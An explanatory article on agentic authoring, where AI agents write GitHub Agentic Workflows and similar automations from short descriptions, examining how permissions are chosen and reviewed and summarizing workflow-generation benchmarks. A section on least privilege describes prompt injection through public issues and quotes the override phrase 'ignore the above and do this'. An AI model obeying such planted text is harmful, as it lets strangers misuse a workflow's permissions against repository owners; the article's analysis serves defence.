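# Agentic authoring: generating agent workflows from plain-language descriptions, and reviewing the permissions they are given

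## What agentic authoring is

Agentic authoring is the use of an AI agent to write an automated workflow from a short description of a task. A second agent then carries out the task. Here, an agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it stops. A tool is any function or program the model can call, such as a command shell or a code repository search. The workflow contains instructions for the second agent, along with settings that determine when it starts, which tools it can call and which operations it has permission to perform. The person who asked for the workflow may not have mentioned any of these settings.

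An agent workflow is authored once, usually with somebody at the keyboard, but it runs repeatedly, perhaps with nobody watching. One sample description from GitHub, the code-hosting company, is a request for a daily report on activity in a repository (a project's store of files and their history). It is two sentences long, apart from a link to GitHub's instructions for the agent, and the resulting workflow runs every day. GitLab, a rival code host, lets teams schedule automations as often as every 15 minutes, which comes to about 35,000 runs a year. A mistake made during authoring is present in every run until somebody corrects it.

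GitHub's own project has a workflow of this kind, jsweep, which cleans up one JavaScript helper file a day. GitHub (2026) describes it as a background process that just runs, which is more or less the goal for all such workflows. The authoring agent writes the workflow, called the generated workflow, and the running agent later carries it out.

### GitHub Actions and the vocabulary of access

GitHub Agentic Workflows is the most convenient case to study because GitHub publishes the instructions that its authoring agent follows. The product is built on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository or at a set time. A conventional Actions workflow is a file in YAML, a text format for settings, that lists the commands to execute. An agentic workflow starts as a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting) in two parts. According to GitHub's documentation,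 the settings block at the top, called the frontmatter, sets the triggers, permissions and allowed writes, while the body contains instructions in ordinary language. A compiler then turns the Markdown file into a lock file, and GitHub's *About* page says that this is the file GitHub Actions executes.

The documentation includes a complete example that produces a daily status report. Its frontmatter sets the trigger to "daily" and grants read access to the repository's contents, its issues (posts in which people report bugs or request work) and its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). It makes the default GitHub tools available, but the only change the workflow can make to the repository is to create an issue containing the report. The frontmatter also grants a "write" permission for Copilot requests, which lets the workflow charge its model calls to the organization's plan for Copilot,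 GitHub's AI assistant. Even in a file this short, reviewers need to know what each entry does to recognize that a permission like this is no cause for alarm.

A permission is an operation that a workflow may perform on a resource, such as reading issues. To use one, a program needs an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request so that the service can tell what the program may do. GitHub Actions issues a built-in token for each run, and the permission list in the frontmatter determines what that token allows. The older alternative is a personal access token, which a person creates and stores in the repository as a secret. It typically outlives any single run. GitHub dropped the general requirement for a personal access token in June 2026. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* presents this change as part of a wider effort to make the product ready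 for production. GitHub still requires a stored personal access token or API key in personal repositories and wherever the model comes from another company.

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for describing and calling them. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the running agent uses the GitHub MCP Server to reach repositories, issues, pull requests and security data. GitHub says authors can also add browser automation, web search and custom servers. Each server an author adds expands what the running agent can read or do, regardless of its task.

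Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Any permission beyond those is an excess permission. The principle is old in computer security, but it has become more urgent with agents because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as instructions. A language model receives its task and its data as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Anyone can open an issue in most public repositories, so a workflow that sorts new issues reads text from strangers, who can include instructions such as "ignore the above and do this". Mynavi News' *GitHub Agentic Workflowsを発表* (2026), a Japanese report on the product's launch, lists prompt injection among the risks that the sandbox, the list of allowed tools and the network isolation help reduce.

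### From a prompt file to general availability

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed GitHub Agentic Workflows with Microsoft Research and Azure Core Upstream. The idea of having an AI write the workflow files seems to be nearly as old as the project, since an early release, *gh aw@v0.1.2*, included custom instructions for teaching an AI to write them.

By late October 2025, GitHub's documentation had a page on agentic authoring, *Authoring Agentic Workflows*. A setup command placed three text files in the repository: general instructions for Copilot, a prompt for creating a workflow, and a prompt for creating reusable workflow components. The user then typed a command in the chat window and described the task. The page recommends this method for drafting a workflow and refining its steps inside an editor, but doesn't cover repairing a workflow after a failed run. GitHub's *Authoring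 Workflows with AI*, from early February 2026, also covers the GitHub website and coding agents such as Claude Code, and it still describes the work as authoring "under your guidance".

The current term was in use by 13 February 2026, when GitHub released the product as a technical preview and listed "Agentic authoring" among its key benefits. By then the definition had grown, and agents could create, edit, debug and optimize workflows. In May 2026 GitHub's documentation had a guide titled *Agentic Authoring*. It describes how an agent can adapt a workflow from another repository, including its permissions, and how an agent can investigate a failed run and open a pull request with the fix. So "authoring" now covers a good deal that happens after the first draft. The agent that chose the settings, or another with the same instructions, can change them later, so it matters what prompts the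 change and what evidence the agent bases it on.

A public preview followed on 11 June 2026. In its announcement, GitHub (2026) emphasized safeguards, including read-only permissions by default and a scan of proposed changes before they are applied. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, the product has been generally available since 28 October 2026 on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans and for every repository on github.com. Rojas reports that GitHub has disclosed no adoption figures since then, and it is unknown how many of the workflows now running were created by an authoring agent. The share may well be large, since GitHub's documentation recommends creating workflows with a coding agent or the VS Code editor.

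### Fixed steps and interpreted instructions

A conventional workflow runs the same commands in the same order every time. An agentic workflow contains an instruction such as "summarize any open blockers", and the agent decides on each run which comments to read and which searches to make. It may make a handful of tool calls on a quiet day and many more on a busy one. In its FAQ, GitHub keeps conventional workflows for builds, tests, deployments and reproducible scripts, and assigns agents work that requires interpretation or investigation, such as sorting issues or drafting documentation.

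GitHub's dynamic workflows for Copilot, introduced in October 2026, are a middle form in which a program fixes the steps and calls on agents only for the parts that need analysis or judgment. *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) gives the example of investigating a service incident. Code collects the logs, several agents each examine a different system, and code determines how to use their findings.

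This distinction affects how permissions are chosen. When the steps are fixed, the author can list the access each one requires, and the combined list is the least privilege for the workflow. When the running agent interprets instructions, no such list exists at the time of authoring, so the author has to predict what the agent will try to do. Granting too much access causes fewer failed runs than granting too little, which creates an incentive to be generous. That incentive does not establish that authoring agents grant too much, but it is a reason to check.

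### Similar products

Other companies sell similar authoring tools. IBM's *Building workflows with AI from integration descriptions* uses a similar term, "agentic integration authoring", for an agent that plans how to meet a stated goal, then builds and deploys the workflow. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets a user build a complete "agent flow" through a conversation, including the connections to other services. Google Cloud's Workflow Builder, in Gemini Enterprise, generates a first version from a description, which the user can refine and then turn on to run on a schedule or in response to events. Elastic's *Author workflows with natural language* describes an agent that writes workflow YAML beside the user's editor, where the user accepts or declines each change. GitLab's scheduled automations, in beta, are similar. The team describes the task in plain language and sets the frequency itself.

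These products differ in what they generate and how the agent gets access to other services. IBM and Microsoft both steer users towards requests of the form "when X happens, do Y". The result is largely a chain of predefined operations, so an agent writes the workflow, but running it may need little or no interpretation. IBM requires users to set up the necessary accounts for each connected service beforehand, and the agent builds with those. Microsoft's Copilot sets up the connections during the conversation. GitLab runs each automation under a dedicated service account with narrowly scoped permissions, which also lets an auditor tell the agent's actions from a person's. In GitHub's product, the authoring agent writes the permission list as a few lines of text in the same file as the instructions. Anyone with access to the repository can read those lines, but they may go unread.

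### Errors that a successful run conceals

Another of GitHub's sample descriptions asks for a workflow that labels new issues by type and priority, spots duplicates and assigns each issue to the right people. An authoring agent given this description might write instructions so loose that the running agent labels feature requests as bugs. The wrong labels would appear on issues that maintainers work with every day, so someone would eventually complain.

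It can also grant too little. The running agent then attempts an operation, the service rejects it, and the error is recorded in the run log, along with model calls, tool calls and network requests. GitHub's debugging procedure is well suited to this problem. A user gives an agent the URL of the failed run, and the agent looks for the root cause. The guide's examples of root causes are missing tools, permission errors and network blocks, all cases in which the workflow lacked something.

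If the configuration grants too many permissions, the labels are still right, the run still succeeds, and the output is identical to what a workflow with tighter permissions would have produced. There is no failed run to give a debugging agent. A workflow can go on like this indefinitely, and each successful run will look like further evidence that its configuration is sound.

GitHub's daily-report example illustrates the asymmetry. The running agent is instructed to cover discussions (forum threads attached to the repository), but its permission list includes only contents, issues and pull requests, and GitHub Actions withholds repository permissions that the list omits. In a private repository, the report would probably omit discussions, and a reader who had started one that day could notice. If the list had instead included a permission the agent didn't need, such as read access to security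 alerts, the same reader would have seen nothing wrong.

Errors in text can also stay hidden. A daily report that omits a serious blocker looks complete to anyone who did not know about the blocker. But a reader can check the report against the repository it describes, while an excess permission does not show in the output at all. It has no effect until something uses it, either because the running agent makes a mistake or because a stranger files an issue with an instruction hidden in it. The permission then determines the most damage that can be done.

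The potential damage depends partly on protections that apply whatever the author chose, such as the sandbox and GitHub's safe outputs, which are pre-declared writes that a separate job checks and performs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. The protection therefore depends on how each workflow is configured, and in agentic authoring an agent writes that configuration.

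Three questions therefore need answers. How does an authoring agent choose the permissions? Does a person or program check them before the workflow begins to run unattended? And after the workflow has run for some months, do its logs contain enough information for an agent or a person to cut the permissions back to those the task uses?

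## How a description becomes a workflow

GitHub's sample request to triage new issues is one sentence long. It covers labels, duplicates, assignments and asking questions when a description is unclear, but it doesn't mention a trigger event, tool or permission. The user pastes in only this request and a link to a file of instructions, and the authoring agent has to produce a working configuration from these.

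### The instructions behind the link

The link leads to GitHub's *Creating Agentic Workflows and Other Actions*, a file written for coding agents. The agent first installs or upgrades gh aw, the command-line extension that contains the compiler. It then identifies which task the user wants, because creating, updating, debugging and upgrading a workflow each have their own prompt file. GitHub tells the agent to read the whole relevant file before doing anything else.

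The prompt file for new workflows is much longer. In a copy from March 2026, GitHub tells the agent to consult a reference for the frontmatter's fields and to fetch a document of workflow patterns and best practices. The agent then clarifies the request, chooses a trigger and tools, declares what the workflow may write, drafts the prompt for the agent that will run it, and compiles the result. Most of the finished settings therefore come more from GitHub's file than from the user's description, and the model chooses any that neither one covers.

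A chatbot may write part of the description. GitHub offers a planning prompt that has any chatbot ask about the goal and then write a structured task description. Another prompt cleans up dictated requests by fixing misheard terms and removing filler words, but it also adds context that the speaker left implicit. The authoring agent can't tell this added context from what the person asked for, so users should read the result before passing it on.

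### Asking or assuming

The March instructions have an interactive mode and a non-interactive one. In the interactive mode the agent opens with a single question, "What do you want to automate today?", and waits. It then asks about the trigger and the task, a little at a time so as not to overwhelm the user. If the task seems to need the network, the agent must ask explicitly about the list of allowed domains. It also has to explain why the task needs each tool it adds. (GitHub tells the agent that it loves emojis, too.)

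By default, only people with write access or higher can trigger a workflow, so an issue from an outsider would not start a run. For a triage workflow that should respond to outsiders, the agent suggests the setting `roles: read`, which lets any signed-in user trigger it. Without this suggestion, a maintainer who didn't know about the setting would discover the problem when the workflow ignored most of the public's bug reports.

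In the non-interactive mode, the user fills in a form with a name, a description and, optionally, additional context. The agent then produces a finished pull request from the form without any conversation. GitHub's web interface is also non-interactive, and the general rule for such cases is to "make reasonable assumptions based on the repository context".

The difference shows in the last part of the triage request, which asks the workflow to assign issues to "the right team members". An interactive agent can ask the user who handles what, while a non-interactive agent might find a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of a repository. If there isn't one, it could look at who fixed similar issues, or write a vague instruction that leaves the agent running the workflow to guess each time. Any of these might be reasonable, but the user has to read the workflow file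 to learn which one the non-interactive agent chose.

Some of GitHub's precautions also require a user who can answer the agent's questions. If a user wants to relax strict mode, a set of stricter compiler checks, the agent must propose a safer alternative and get the user to confirm explicitly that they understand the risk. The agent can't get that confirmation when the request arrives in a form.

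GitHub recommends using a coding agent or VS Code, both of which allow a conversation with the user, but this conversation is a limited check on permissions. The suggested questions cover the trigger, the task, the network, browser automation and who may start a run. None of them is about the permission list, and the agent is required to explain itself only about tools, so permissions may never come up.

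### Matching the task to tools

The agent chooses tools largely by looking up the kind of task in a set of rules. The main ones in the March instructions are these:

| If the task involves | The agent declares |
|---|---|
| Reading issues, pull requests or code on GitHub | The `github` tool with its `default` toolset |
| Fetching web pages | `web-fetch`, with a list of allowed domains |
| Operating a browser | `playwright`, with a list of allowed domains |
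| Analyzing source code | `serena`, set to the repository's main language, or an analyzer such as CodeQL |
| Converting audio or video | A setup step that installs FFmpeg |
| Changing something on GitHub | A safe output |
| Writing to email, Slack or another outside service | A custom safe-output job |

A toolset is a named group of GitHub operations. GitHub tells the authoring agent to use the default group instead of listing individual tools, so a triage workflow gets the whole group, including any parts it never uses. The agent could give triage a narrower set, as GitHub does in its own example of a weekly issue report, which includes only the `issues` toolset.

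The rule for writes is stricter. GitHub's tools include operations that create issues and post comments directly, but the agent must never recommend them. It must instead declare each kind of write as a safe output.

The running agent also gets a command shell and a file editor by default. Both run inside the sandbox, and the shell accepts every command. By August 2026 GitHub was telling agents not to restrict the shell unnecessarily, on the grounds that the sandbox contains it. The advice in a fork of GitHub's repository, a copy that somebody else maintains, is to limit workflows that read text from users, as triage does, to a few named commands, such as those for printing and searching text. The fork has no official standing, but its rule would leave the triage agent with far fewer commands than GitHub's advice does.

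An author can also limit what the running agent sees. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes one setting that restricts the agent to certain repositories and another that hides content below a chosen level of trust. The second is awkward for triage in a public repository, because a high threshold would hide issues filed by strangers, which are much of what the workflow is meant to sort.

GitHub tells the authoring agent to keep the frontmatter minimal and leave out any setting that has a sensible default. This keeps the file short, but readers have to know the defaults to understand what the workflow can do. The defaults include a 20-minute limit on the agent's work, a maximum of 500 rounds of model responses and tool calls, and a budget of 1,000 AI credits, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter*. A triage workflow that followed the rule would have all of these limits and a full shell without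 listing any of them in its file.

### The triage request, phrase by phrase

The names of the available writes, and how many of each a run may make, come from GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. With those and the March instructions, each phrase of the triage request leads to a setting:

| Phrase in the request | Setting | Default limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| "new issues" | `on: issues`, type `opened` | n/a |
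| "label them by type and priority" | `add-labels` | 5 calls |
| "identify duplicates" | `github` tool, `issues: read` | n/a |
| "ask clarifying questions" | `add-comment` | 1 comment |
| "assign them to the right team members" | `assign-to-user` | 1 assignment |

The workflow file might then look like this. It is an illustration built from the instructions, not the output of a real session.

```
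---
description: Sort new issues, flag duplicates and assign an owner
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
  # add "roles: read" so that outsiders' issues start a run
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [default]
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
  add-comment:
  assign-to-user:
---

# Issue triage

Read the issue that started this run.

- Add one type label (bug, enhancement, question or documentation)
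  and one priority label (high, medium or low).
- Search open and closed issues for duplicates.
- If the description is too unclear to act on, ask for what is missing.
- Assign the person whom CODEOWNERS lists for the affected code.

Put duplicates and questions in the same comment.
```

The other field names match GitHub's current reference pages. The `roles` setting appears only as a comment because it comes from the March instructions, and its name or position may have changed since. Without it or an equivalent, the workflow would respond only to issues from the team.

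Even choosing the trigger takes some judgment. GitHub's rule for issue automation is to start on both `opened` and `edited`, but the request refers to "new issues", so the illustration uses `opened` alone. The workflow therefore posts its question and doesn't run again to check for an answer. Adding `edited` would make it run whenever the author revised the description, even to correct a typo, and it might post another comment each time because the limit of one comment applies to each run separately. If the author replies in a comment, as most people would, neither trigger fires, because GitHub Actions treats a new comment as a different event.

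The same gap exists in "Issue Clarifier", a simple example workflow that people at GitHub Next and Microsoft Research published in *Safe Agentic Automation*. It starts when somebody opens an issue, and if the issue is unclear, it posts a comment asking for more details. Its trigger doesn't include replies, so it doesn't run again when somebody answers. That is fine for many teams, since a maintainer will read the reply anyway, but somebody who asked for "clarifying questions" may have expected a conversation.

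Labels are harder to get right than they look. GitHub has separate features for an issue's type and for custom fields such as priority, and the reference lists a safe output for each. The verb "label" suggests ordinary labels, so the illustration uses those. A new GitHub repository comes with labels such as `bug` and `enhancement` but none for priority, so the agent has to find the team's own priority labels or invent some. The illustration uses invented ones. A non-interactive agent might well invent them too, and the team would soon notice.

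In the March instructions, the sample form describes a workflow that labels issues by their content, but the sample workflow can only post comments. Neither `add-labels` nor `assign-to-user` appears in the file, so the agent has to find them in the separate reference, which GitHub tells it to consult. An agent that copied the sample instead would produce a triage workflow that couldn't label anything. This mistake would show up, because the running agent can report a missing tool.

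Because the request uses the word "identify" for duplicates, the workflow mentions them in a comment and does not close the issue. GitHub has a safe output for closing issues, and a less cautious authoring agent might have added it. The workflow gets read access to contents and issues, as in GitHub's sample, although the general rule in the same instructions is to grant read access to everything.

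Adding a few words to the request can change several settings. One version in GitHub's guide adds "have it run on our self-hosted runners", meaning the organization's own machines. The authoring agent then sets the machine for the main and supporting jobs. It also declares the outside domains the workflow needs, moves temporary files to a suitable folder and avoids assuming administrator rights, none of which the user mentioned.

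### Writing the prompt

In the body of the file, the authoring agent turns the request into instructions that another model can follow without the user present. Under the March instructions, the agent should write clear, actionable text and follow good prompt engineering practices. Where the prompt needs the text of an issue, the agent should insert a sanitized version instead of the raw text of the event. This matters for triage because the text usually comes from whoever filed the issue.

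GitHub's instructions also require a workflow that summarizes repository activity to credit the people who triggered, reviewed or merged a bot's work. They give "The team leveraged Copilot to deliver 30 PRs" as an example of correct framing, and a sentence about the Copilot bot staging a takeover as an incorrect one. This rule hardly affects triage, but a manager who asks for a daily activity report will get this framing without having asked for it, and may never learn that it came from the instructions. The rule is defensible in that a person did start each of those jobs, but it also requires the agent to present automation as a positive productivity tool, which is a matter of opinion.

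### Compiling and committing

After writing the file, the agent compiles it in strict mode. If there are errors, the agent fixes them and recompiles until the workflow compiles successfully. GitHub instructs the agent never to leave a workflow broken. If strict mode rejects a setting, the agent should change the workflow to meet the requirement before it considers turning off the check.

The authoring agent and the compiler both add details that the user didn't specify. When a user asks for a daily report, GitHub wants the authoring agent to write `schedule: daily` without a time. The compiler then picks one, such as 5:43, so that workflows across GitHub don't all start at midnight. It also adds a way to start the workflow by hand. If the daily report is an issue, the authoring agent adds a setting that closes the previous day's issue, to prevent clutter.

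A workflow can compile and still not do what the user wanted, because successful compilation shows only that the configuration is valid. If the agent left the `safe-outputs` block out of the triage workflow, GitHub would by default allow the running agent to create one issue. The workflow could then open a new issue about the issue it was supposed to label.

The next step depends on how the user made the request. An agent working from a form opens a pull request that contains the workflow and the lock file, explains what the workflow does and links to the original form. In GitHub's tutorial for coding agents, the agent stops after compiling and asks the user to review both files. The file linked in the triage request contains less cautious instructions, under which the agent commits and pushes its changes, or opens a pull request if the default branch is protected. If that branch is unprotected,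 a coding agent that followed these instructions exactly would push the workflow straight to it. The next issue would then trigger the workflow if the credentials for the model were already in place.

A form leaves a record of the user's original description, but a conversation with a coding agent may leave none in the repository. The current frontmatter has an optional `intent` field for the outcome a workflow is meant to achieve, rather than what it does. For a triage workflow, it might read "Maintainers see urgent bugs on the day somebody reports them". A reviewer could later check the workflow's permissions and writes against that sentence, even if nobody remembers the conversation.

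### Changes since March 2026

GitHub keeps revising these instructions. In March the authoring agent put the prompt in a separate file that the workflow loaded at the start of each run, so that people could edit the prompt without recompiling. By August GitHub wanted exactly one Markdown workflow file and no separate documentation, which seems to rule out the extra file. In March the authoring agent was also supposed to consider a setting that opened an issue when the running agent lacked a tool, but reports of missing tools are now always available.

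The recommended way to reach GitHub's data has also changed. In March, the agent was supposed to use a local MCP server and avoid the remote one. GitHub now calls the local server the "legacy default" and recommends `gh-proxy` instead. In this mode, the running agent uses GitHub's command-line program, which is already signed in, and no GitHub MCP server starts. The older modes are still available for workflows that need MCP toolsets.

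The March instructions also don't include `copilot-requests: write`, the permission for billing model calls to an organization's Copilot plan. An agent that relied on those instructions would leave the permission out, so the workflow would need a stored token to call its model.

The March instructions pointed to a copy of the field reference inside the user's repository. By August, GitHub was directing agents to the latest versions of both the reference and the prompt files on its own site. This keeps agents up to date with the compiler, but two people who make the same request a month apart may get different settings, and their workflow files might not record which instructions the agent read. Users can avoid this by linking to the instructions for a numbered release.

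### Starting from somebody else's workflow

An author can also start from an existing workflow in another repository. The command `gh aw add` copies it and records where it came from in a `source` field, and `gh aw update` later fetches any changes. GitHub tries to keep local edits when it merges an update and leaves conflicts for the user to resolve. Owners who don't want others to import a workflow can mark it `private: true`.

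For bigger changes, GitHub suggests "remixing", in which the authoring agent analyzes the original workflow, identifies its dependencies, adapts the configuration and validates the result. GitHub intends this for one-time migrations, where the new workflow doesn't need to stay in sync with the original. For plain imports, GitHub described an agent in February 2026 that would fetch a workflow, set up its secrets and permissions, compile it, and commit and push the changes, all from one request. The same request can include modifications. One example in GitHub's *Copilot Agent Files support for Agentic Workflows* imports an issue-triage workflow and switches it to Claude.

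A copied workflow file keeps all of its frontmatter. A copied triage workflow therefore has another team's trigger, permissions, tools and writes, and its prompt may name labels and people the new repository doesn't have. The new team will notice the wrong names on the first day, but it may not notice a permission left over from a step it has deleted. GitHub's sample request for a remix includes an instruction to adapt the permissions. For imports in general, GitHub advises using only trusted sources and reviewing what the workflow does before adding it.

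Updates can also bring new settings. If the original maintainers add a permission to their triage workflow, a team that runs `gh aw update` would receive it along with any improvements to the prompt. The team has to read the frontmatter to see what else changed.

Some settings don't appear in the copied file because a workflow can import shared components from other files, including tools, setup steps, MCP servers and prompts. If a shared component defines credentials for a GitHub App (an identity with its own permissions that an organization installs on its repositories), every workflow that imports the component inherits those credentials unless the workflow declares its own. A triage file with a single import line may therefore contain only part of the configuration, with the rest in the imported file.

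### The same task in a visual builder

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, by contrast, a user describes an agent flow and gets a diagram. The flow consists of connectors, packaged links to outside services that each have a fixed set of triggers and actions. A triage flow would start with a trigger from a GitHub connector, pass the text of the issue to a model for classification, and take a different action for each result. A reader can see each possible write as a step in the diagram, and the flow can take only the actions its steps provide for.

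The access behind those steps is harder to see. A user sets up a connection by signing in to an account, and the connection acts with that account's rights. A step that only adds a comment may therefore rely on an account that can do much more, although the flow can use those rights only through the actions in the diagram.

For labels and assignments, the fixed steps would probably work as well as GitHub's running agent. Finding duplicates is harder to lay out as fixed steps, because whether to search again, and for what, depends on what the last search found.

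## How often generated workflows work

Researchers have measured authoring most thoroughly in visual builders. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models could write workflows for Dify, a platform where people build agent workflows by connecting boxes in a diagram. The best model's workflows gave the right output in 60% of test cases. That is far too low for anything that runs unattended, although the models date from late 2025 and the figure needs some interpretation.

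### The Chat2Workflow benchmark

In the benchmark, a workflow is a graph of nodes and edges in which no path leads back to an earlier node. Each node is one operation with its parameters filled in, such as a call to a language model, a Google search or an if-else test. Each edge runs from a specific output of one node to the next node, so an if-else node can lead to two different places. The model picks from 20 common types of node, explains its plan and writes the graph in JSON, a text format for structured data. A program then converts the JSON into a YAML file that Dify can import.

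Student volunteers derived the tasks from real configurations for Dify and Coze, a similar platform. Each of the 27 tasks is a conversation of two to four rounds in which the user requests a workflow and then asks for changes. In one task, the user first asks for a workflow that turns a description of someone's learning goals into a study plan, then asks for it to produce a full set of tutorials instead, with a syllabus first and then material for each chapter. The conversations contain 79 instructions, each with three test cases, for a total of 237.

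The pass rate is the share of instructions for which the model wrote a valid workflow. In a valid workflow, the file imports, the input and output variables match the ones requested, and the graph agrees with the model's stated plan and includes every node the task requires. The resolve rate is the share of test cases in which the workflow runs and its output meets the instruction. GPT-5.1 judges the output text, using a reference answer if there is one. Three people reviewed a sample of these judgments, and in 93% of cases all three agreed that GPT-5.1 had followed the grading rules.

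| Model | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.17% | 60.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.31% | 47.96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.51% | 47.40% |
| GLM-4.7 (best open model) | 69.20% | 46.55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.26% | 34.46% |
| Qwen-3-8B (smallest model) | 13.92% | 6.61% |

Every model had a lower resolve rate than pass rate. The difference was largest for GLM-4.6 on education tasks, where 73% of its workflows were valid but only 25% of test cases produced the correct result. Software development tasks had the lowest average resolve rate across the 15 models, and even Gemini resolved only 44% of those cases. This category has only three tasks, so one badly handled conversation could change that figure a lot.

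Some features of the benchmark inflate the scores. Reviewers kept an instruction only if it was clear enough for a person to rebuild the intended workflow from it without ambiguity. They would have rejected a request to assign issues to "the right team members". In addition, a program checks only that output files have the right type, so a workflow whose sole output is a PDF report gets credit for any PDF, whatever it contains.

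Other features put the models at a disadvantage. Qwen-3-VL-Plus carries out the language-model steps in every workflow, so some failures may have come from it rather than from the model that wrote the workflow. The pass checks also reject some workflows that might have run correctly. On the study-plan task, for example, GLM-4.6 failed because its graph used two node types missing from its own list.

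Nobody seems to have published Chat2Workflow scores for newer models. A second benchmark, *ComfyFlow*, has 400 tasks for ComfyUI, a tool for building image-generation workflows. It was also hard for GPT-5.1 and the Claude models of the time. Current models would probably do better on both, but it is unclear by how much.

### Errors, revisions and repair

Zhong and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds:

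- Format errors are mistakes in the text of the file, such as an unclosed bracket.
- Graph errors are faults in the structure, such as an isolated node or an edge to a node that doesn't exist.
- Semantic errors are misunderstandings of how a node works, such as giving it the wrong kind of variable.
- Consistency errors include graphs that contradict the model's own plan and workflows that do something other than what the user asked for.

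A program can find format and graph errors without knowing anything about the task, and some semantic errors if somebody has written rules for each node. But it may find no errors in a workflow that does the wrong task.

GitHub's workflows would probably show a different mix of failures from Chat2Workflow's, because they have no graph to get wrong and the compiler catches many mistakes in the settings. Chat2Workflow's figures are a better guide to products that generate diagrams. Misunderstanding the request is a risk with both kinds of workflow.

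For most models, scores fell as the conversation went on, faster at first and then levelling off. Zhong and colleagues attribute the levelling off to models having grasped the core logic by then. It may also be partly because tasks with only two rounds drop out of the third-round average, which is how they explain GPT-5.2's slight improvement in round three. Either way, asking an agent to revise a workflow carries some risk to the parts that already worked, and a team will probably revise a workflow more than once if it runs for months.

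Zhong and colleagues also tried automatic repair. Their agent gets written guidelines and a summary of the variables from earlier rounds, and a program checks each workflow it produces. If the check fails, repair modules fix four common faults, including broken JSON and nodes in an impossible order, and the agent has up to five attempts. This setup raised the resolve rate by 4.78 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by 6.05 points for GPT-5.2, to about 53% for the latter. Some of that gain may have come from the guidelines and summaries rather than the repairs.

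The repair loop resembles GitHub's instruction to recompile until there are no errors. It is worth having, but it left most of GPT-5.2's failures unfixed, and GPT-5.2 with repair still did worse than Gemini without repair. Other researchers have tried changing how the workflow represents the task.

### Making each step declare its data

A valid workflow can still fail because its steps are vague about which information they need. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, give the example of a medical procedure that sends patients to either complex care or chronic disease care. Patients qualify for complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent acute episode. An agent given the whole patient file may follow the doctor's request for chronic care and overlook a recent episode of heart failure. It may also read the "or" as "and" and require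 both conditions.

The ARTIC compiler turns a written procedure into steps that each declare which intermediate results, called artifacts, they read and write. The step that decides on complex care receives the risk score and the record of recent care, but not the doctor's request. Ordinary Python code moves the work from one step to the next, so an agent can't skip a step or take the wrong branch after a correct decision.

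To decide where to split the procedure, ARTIC estimates how hard each step would be for an agent:

- Control-flow complexity depends on the number of independent paths through the step's logic.
- Context pressure is the amount of text the agent has to carry. The estimate adds up consecutive parts, counts only the longest branch of an if-else and multiplies the body of a loop by the expected number of repeats.
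- Compaction pressure is the most information that would have to survive if the agent's context filled up and had to be condensed partway through.

ARTIC also counts the total size of the artifacts as a cost, which discourages it from splitting the procedure more than necessary.

A language model does the rewriting, so ARTIC checks the result. Some checks are mechanical. For example, if a procedure retrieves the medical record only for high-risk patients but a later step reads it for everyone, the compiler reports that the record is missing on one path. To find errors of meaning, a model invents test cases and works through the original and the compiled version separately to see whether they agree. In one example, a test case with a referral from someone not entitled to make one revealed that the compiled workflow, unlike the original, checked only that a referral existed.

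Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 procedures, most of them industrial, with three models as the running agent. They compared it with giving the agent the original text, having another agent rewrite the text more clearly, and having a coding agent turn the procedure into a Python program:

| Form of the procedure | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 46% | 60% |
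| Rewritten text | 66% | 46% | 76% |
| Python program | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| ARTIC | 85% | 82% | 85% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize ARTIC's average advantage of 28 points over the original text. Its advantage over the Python program is about 11 points, and many teams would try a program first. ARTIC did worse than the original text on one procedure, warehouse inspection, where its version succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 80% for the original, with Qwen3-235B as the running agent.

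They also ran the generation method from *Chat2Workflow* on the same procedures, where it averaged 32%. Three procedures scored 100%, seven scored zero, and the medical one scored 52%. The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because it relies on more guidance from a person than it got here. Still, one would expect this pattern when an agent writes a workflow once and then runs it many times, since a mistake in the workflow can spoil every case. Trying each workflow on a handful of cases would have exposed most of these failures.

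The consistency results come only from the medical procedure, which has 25 cases. The chance that ten runs of a case were all correct was 16% with the original text and about 72% with ARTIC. When Xu and colleagues switched off both the step-splitting and the checks, the compiled workflow solved no cases, while the plain text solved 48%. The exact percentages are imprecise with so few cases, but turning a procedure into a program without any checks can evidently be worse than leaving it as text.

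Compiling the industrial procedures typically took under five minutes and cost under $3 on average with GLM-5, not counting later repairs. The main obstacle to using ARTIC for agentic authoring is that it needs a full written procedure, while a user might type only one sentence about triaging issues.

### Searching for a better workflow

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates workflows from a team's past requests, each of which must have a correct answer and a log of the tool calls that produced it. The system finds the most common pattern of tool calls in these logs and builds a first workflow around it. It then looks for improvements by running each candidate workflow on past requests.

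The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of alternatives and spends more effort on the promising branches. Here each point in the tree is a complete workflow. FlowScout walks down the tree, at each level choosing the workflow with the highest value of

`Q + λ · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))`

where Q is the average score so far along that branch, n is the number of times the search has visited the workflow, N is the number for its parent and λ sets how much the search favors unfamiliar options. A language model then reads the record of what went wrong when that workflow ran and proposes changes. It might add a tool call, insert a branch or reword a prompt. FlowScout runs the new version, updates the scores and repeats this up to 30 times. It keeps the version that does best on a separate set of requests.

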